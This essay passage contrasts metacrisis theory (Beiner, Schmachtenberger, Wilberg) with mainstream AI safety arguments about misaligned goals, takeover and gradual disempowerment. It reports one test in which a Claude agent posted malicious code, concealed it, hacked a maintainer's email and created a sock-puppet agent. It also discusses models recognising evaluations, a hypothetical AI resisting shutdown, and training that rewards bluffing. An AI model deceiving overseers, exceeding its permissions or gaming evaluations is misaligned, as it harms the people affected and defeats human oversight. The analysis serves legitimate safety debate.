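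Culture could also work through politics. A public that no longer accepted the race could elect governments that banned it and punished anyone who continued. This wouldn't require the labs to change their minds, and it is the most plausible way to reconcile Beiner's optimism with the trap. But a ban needs a bureaucracy, with inspectors, definitions and reporting forms. Beiner isn't contradicting himself here, because he wants to take apart only "excessive" bureaucracy. His example is a collapsed motorway bridge that Pennsylvania rebuilt in 12 days after its governor declared an emergency to get around the usual rules. Still, his belief that "the only real control arises when we let go" would be little help in inspecting data centres. Hobbes's answer to distrust, a power strong enough to enforce the peace, is closer to what a ban requires.

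Time is another problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Beiner is more hopeful that people can avoid it, and doesn't say when it might come. If culture changes over a lifetime, his approach needs a delay at least as much as theirs does. He also can't rely on the dominator model reaching its limits first. He says mimicry is one of the areas where it is reaching them, but AI keeps getting better at mimicry.

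### The case of Ari Kuschnir's films

Beiner is also enthusiastic about one use of AI, film-making. In 2024 his friend Ari Kuschnir, a film-maker, used AI to make a film of Donald Trump drinking ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. Beiner writes in *Team Light Can Save the World* that he and Kuschnir promoted the film together and that it had a million views in less than a week. Kuschnir later made another about world leaders having spiritual awakenings, and Beiner credits him with "AI creative consultancy" on *Leviathan*.

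Beiner values these films because they move "beyond postmodern cynicism" and show political realities "we know aren't real, but feel in our hearts could be". In his paradox, they are the kind of abstraction that frees people, since they help viewers imagine another world that they know is imaginary. Trump's ayahuasca ceremony is a fairly safe example, but the same tools can make a fake speech that viewers believe.

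If the medium matters more than the content, as McLuhan argued, the defence is harder to make, because even a hopeful film made with AI teaches its audience to accept images that come from no camera and no body. Beiner could reply that how someone uses the tool matters most, and that a director working with AI to make an obvious fantasy is closer to partnership than to domination. That is reasonable, but he would have to give up much of McLuhan's claim.

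Other film-makers object for more practical reasons. Khattak, Cohen and Taylor discuss the ethics of generative AI in *Who Holds the Camera?*. Taylor, an educator, moved from graphic art to documentaries after AI took over many of the opportunities in that field. Cohen, a screenwriter, says corporations "need our consent" to use artists' work and that anything else is theft. Khattak, a computer scientist who also makes films, wants better data practices and model design, a position that leaves room for a version of the technology artists could accept. Beiner promised a conversation about "tensions around AI art" and put "controversies" in the subtitle of the Kuschnir interview, but his written introduction only praises the films. The objections matter for his own argument because taking artists' work without asking is a clear case of the extraction he opposes.

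His support for the films is compatible with his hope of avoiding superintelligence, since a person can want AI that makes videos without wanting AI that outthinks humanity. But it conflicts with his views on attention. In May 2025, in the same introduction, Beiner complained that the internet was "flooded with content", capped his Instagram following, and recommended Kuschnir's latest AI film, which had 300,000 views within days. He might answer that he was asking for quality instead of quantity, and that the film has it. But he also said he capped his following because a growing account makes Mark Zuckerberg richer. By the same reasoning, paying for a video generator from a company in the AI race helps to fund the race.

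## How the framing relates to mainstream AI safety

Beiner traces the danger of AI to the culture that builds it, while mainstream AI safety researchers usually start with the AI system itself. Their best-known argument would apply even if developers felt no alienation from the universe.

### The argument from misaligned goals

Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review of the book, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds five premises in it. The book defends the first three at length and mostly assumes the other two:

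1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it tried.
2. It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
3. Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.
4. Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own.
5. There have been enough warning signs already, so it makes no sense to wait for more.

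The reviewer finds the premise about power most convincing. People who plan to contain a superintelligence are compared to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies without knowing which clues will give them away.

The premise about goals depends on how training works, since developers can reward a model's outputs but can't simply write a goal into it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of the model's answers determine the reward. Paul Christiano, who helped invent this method, and Geoffrey Hinton now consider it a temporary fix. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they object because it gives the model an incentive to score highly, which is not the same as helping people. A system that learned the wrong goal could kill people without hating them, by using up the oxygen, by producing too much waste heat, or in the course of making sure that nobody built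 a rival.

The reviewer wasn't sure that the problem of goals is insoluble, since training already makes models reliable on many easy questions. The reviewer thought the book's weakest point was its suggestion that a lab might accidentally create superintelligence overnight. If progress is slower, people could wait for clearer evidence before banning anything.

Some of that evidence has since appeared. In a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a difficult task. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and hacked the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the first agent's request. This shows that a trained system can deceive people when doing so is useful. It's weaker evidence for a takeover,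 because the agent was still trying to do its assigned task.

Christiano spoke about AI takeover in Toronto in November 2026, in a lecture series that Hinton hosts. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person fighting the American military. He thinks many people would probably die, and that the survivors would lose control of their future. He puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

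A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the labs don't slow down. Both figures are expert judgements rather than model outputs. However, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

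Christiano is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but hopes AI systems will help find a solution. His remedy is also more limited. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, with governments tracking every data centre much as they track nuclear material. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He estimates that better security would take at least a few months and possibly a year. Without it, a lab that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, admits that few people share this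 view.

### Cause, timing and remedy

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is dangerous mainly because nobody has the technical knowledge to ensure that a very capable system has the goals its developers intended. Schmachtenberger attributes the danger to the pursuit of narrow goals, which is much older than AI but which AI speeds up.

The two sides also disagree about when the harm begins. In the argument from misaligned goals, the catastrophe begins once a system is capable enough to resist correction, and anything before that is a warning. Metacrisis theorists think the harm is already well under way. For example, a chatbot may keep lonely teenagers talking because the company earns more when they stay. A metacrisis theorist would see this as the danger itself, while someone worried about a takeover might see a bad product that a regulator could soon fix.

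The two sides propose different remedies because they identify different causes. Mainstream AI safety advocates want better training methods, better security and a pause or ban, while metacrisis writers want different incentives and institutions. Beiner also wants a different relationship with the world.

They agree most about competition. Christiano says that the attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" could create a "race to the bottom" among developers (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*), which is the trap in the two-lab example. One of the worst situations he can imagine is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary has obtained the technology. But in his account, competition is dangerous mainly because it deprives developers of the time they need to solve a hard technical problem. If that problem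 turned out to be easy, he would have much less reason to fear the race, while Schmachtenberger would still worry about what the winners did with their machines.

Beiner and mainstream AI safety researchers also agree to some extent about trust. Christiano warned that an AI system resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company. Beiner would call this a failure of sensemaking, and it would be worse in a country where people already distrusted every source of news. So rebuilding trust could make an AI takeover harder even if Beiner is wrong about why people build AI.

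### A wise developer and an obedient machine

In a hypothetical society without any of the faults that metacrisis theorists find in this one, people trust one another, nobody wants to dominate anyone, and a single public laboratory develops AI with no rivals, investors or deadline. Honest, careful people rate the system's answers. An answer of "I don't know" gets half a point. A bluff gets a full point if the rater believes it and nothing if the rater catches it.

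The raters catch 95% of bluffs on easy questions, so a bluff earns 0.05 points on average and training discourages it. They catch only 40% on hard questions, where a bluff earns an average of 0.6 points, more than an honest answer. The system learns to be honest only when people can check its answers. Nobody in the laboratory wanted this, and making the raters kinder or wiser wouldn't change it unless they also caught more bluffs.

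Patience would help by giving the laboratory time to notice the problem and change the scoring. If it deducted a full point for each bluff the raters caught, bluffing on hard questions would earn only 0.2. But someone has to discover the bluffing first. Christiano says that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. The laboratory could therefore test its system for years, see nothing wrong and release it in good faith.

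A metacrisis theorist could reply that a wise society wouldn't build a machine it couldn't check. That's a good reply, but it makes technical knowledge part of wisdom, because someone has to know that the checks are inadequate. Schmachtenberger's account of narrow goals fits the ratings, which leave something out, as the hunger agency's count did. His call for wider goals is less useful here, because the laboratory already has wide goals and can't build them into the machine.

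Suppose researchers solve this problem, and every AI system does exactly what its owner means. The owners are still today's companies and governments. Say ten companies fish the same waters, which hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows by 20% a year before the catch. If each company takes two tonnes a year, the stock stays the same. If each asks its AI to find more fish and takes three tonnes a year, the stock falls to 90 tonnes after one year, 46 after four and less than one after six.

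The AI systems may well have predicted that the fishery would collapse, but each owner would still have had a reason to keep fishing, because the other nine would take any fish left behind. A government could similarly ask its AI for a list of everyone likely to attend a protest. In both cases the AI systems follow their instructions, so the argument from misaligned goals doesn't apply, but the metacrisis framing would lead one to expect such outcomes.

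People in AI safety do think about this danger. *AI risk can we thread the needle*, a 2025 talk for newcomers, presents "successful alignment to narrow interests" as a risk alongside loss of control. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill urges effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to problems such as the concentration of power and AI's effects on what people believe. Obedient AI could also help the fishing companies negotiate a quota and catch cheaters, but only if they wanted a quota, and a company that expected to outfish the others might not.

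### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that lies between a sudden takeover and the misuse of obedient machines. In the paper's account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do things. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People whom an institution needs can refuse to cooperate, which gives them influence even where they have few formal rights.

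AI could weaken people's influence over companies and states by doing their work better or more cheaply. A company that replaces its staff has less to fear from a strike. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep wage earners content, much as some oil states can ignore their citizens. The effects can also spread, because companies that depend less on workers may use their wealth to change laws or public opinion. Each replacement might look sensible to the person making it, and no AI system would have to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still permanently lose the ability to influence their future.

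The outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is close to the one Christiano fears, but the process is closer to Schmachtenberger's plough. A company that kept its human workers could lose to one that didn't, so competition would push both to replace them. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because the owners would be under the same pressure. They want people to measure how much influence humans still have over institutions, and to protect it before it disappears.

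One reasonable objection is that people can lose economic importance without losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies court them because they vote. Voters who saw the change coming could tax AI companies and secure an income for everyone while they still had the power to do so. Much depends on whether they would act in time. A slow loss of influence would give them longer to act than a takeover would, but it would be less obvious when they needed to.

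### What Wilberg thinks AI governance can learn

Jonah Wilberg has made the most direct attempt to connect the two fields. In his 2025 slides, he lists five ideas from metacrisis theory and concedes that AI governance researchers already know three of them well, including the point about Moloch. He thinks they have more to learn from the idea that civilisation itself is misaligned and Schmachtenberger's "third attractor".

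An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards. In *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, the written version of the talk, Wilberg explains that Schmachtenberger sees the world moving towards one of two bad states. In one, a failure to coordinate leads to a catastrophe such as ecological collapse or unaligned AI. In the other, a government or some other authority prevents the catastrophe by taking dictatorial control. The third attractor would be a society that could coordinate without concentrating power and could realistically develop from the present one.

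Wilberg argues that AI governance researchers concentrate on preventing coordination failures and should give equal attention to preventing dictatorship. This is the most useful part of his proposal because it affects practical decisions. For example, an agency that could enter any data centre could enforce a pause on AI development, but it could also help a ruler monopolise AI. A designer who considered both dangers might let courts or rival countries check the agency's power. Wilberg also wants more research on AI-enabled coups and on AI tools that help large groups deliberate, and mentions Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a model.

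Beiner acknowledges that people are already doing some of this work, so his framework would mostly change priorities. He goes further on what AI should align to. He argues that neither obedience to one person nor conformity to current institutions would guarantee a good outcome, as the example of the fishing companies shows. He proposes aligning AI to "real values" instead. That is a better target but much harder to define, and people who disagree about values would also disagree about whether a system had met it.

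### Too broad to test, too slow to help?

Robert Bunge, a college teacher who is sympathetic to metacrisis theory, raised a similar problem in reply to Wilberg's talk. Calling civilisation misaligned requires a standard of proper alignment, and Bunge asked whether any civilisation in history had met it. He also doubted that "civilisation" was a well-defined system. Wilberg had already doubted this himself, and changed the term to "global system" in the written version, which is less loaded but still leaves the standard undefined.

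The Effective Altruism Forum dialogue about the root cause of the metacrisis drew a related objection. The dialogue is between Amina, who runs an AI safety project, and Diego, an employee who has become interested in the metacrisis. Diego describes what amounts to the wisdom gap and blames it on an immature culture, meaning its values, symbols, assumptions and ways of making sense of the world. One reader objected that this lumps together things of very different importance. The reader also pointed out that countries have often coordinated when it mattered, as with nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals.

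The dialogue's author defended a wider idea of evidence. When challenged on whether modern life has damaged mental health, the author granted that this is hard to measure but said it "feels so true" from experience. Such a feeling can be a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle a disagreement with someone who feels differently.

Wilberg's own slides raise another problem for the claim of a common cause. He finds no single dynamic behind the fourteen examples in *Meditations on Moloch*, and distinguishes perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection. If he is right, ending the race between AI labs could leave the perverse incentives inside each lab in place.

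A narrower theory would be easier to test. *Metacrisis*, Wilberg's overview of the subject, discusses earlier work by Lane and van der Leeuw, who traced the financial, energy and climate crises to the way society organises innovation. Wilberg connects this to Schmachtenberger's point that AI companies gain by moving first at the expense of safety. If the reward for moving first is a major cause of harm, industries where regulators must approve each product before sale should cause less harm. Researchers could check whether they do, and the theory would be weaker if they don't.

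The dialogue also shows that the broad version offers little guidance on what to do. Its characters rate the metacrisis ten out of ten for scale and nine for neglect, but only two for how easy it would be to make progress. One commenter thought a single solution to five problems was less likely to exist than several specialised ones. That seems right as a starting assumption, though some measures help with several problems at once. For example, a treaty body that could verify compliance might be useful for both AI and biological weapons.

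Amina's main objection is that culture changes too slowly. She asks whether a doctor should treat a heart attack with a low-fat diet or a defibrillator. Diego replies that powerful AI may take longer to arrive than she expects, that culture can change quickly, and that AI could speed up that change. Christiano's estimates make it much riskier to count on powerful AI arriving late. Culture could also change quickly for the worse, as Beiner's own view of the internet suggests.

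Diego's better argument against relying on technical fixes alone is that even if the first ten powerful AI systems are safe, the eleventh might not be, and other dangerous technologies will follow. Amina answers that the safe systems could stop the unsafe one, but this wouldn't remove the pressure to build the next dangerous technology. Suppose a society that never deals with the causes of that pressure develops ten such technologies over a century, each with a 5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

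This is a strong reason to work on the causes, but not to neglect the emergency, since nobody can reform a culture after losing control of it. Christiano's proposal does a little of both, because he wants to slow down now partly so that governments and companies can build the means to slow down again later.

The objection about speed also applies less to institutions than to culture. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, without first having to change how people felt about nature. Rules for AI would be harder to agree on, because the potential gains are larger and violations may be easier to hide. Still, governments could plausibly agree on them within the few years that Christiano is worried about, while it is hard to imagine a worldwide change in how people relate to the cosmos happening that quickly.
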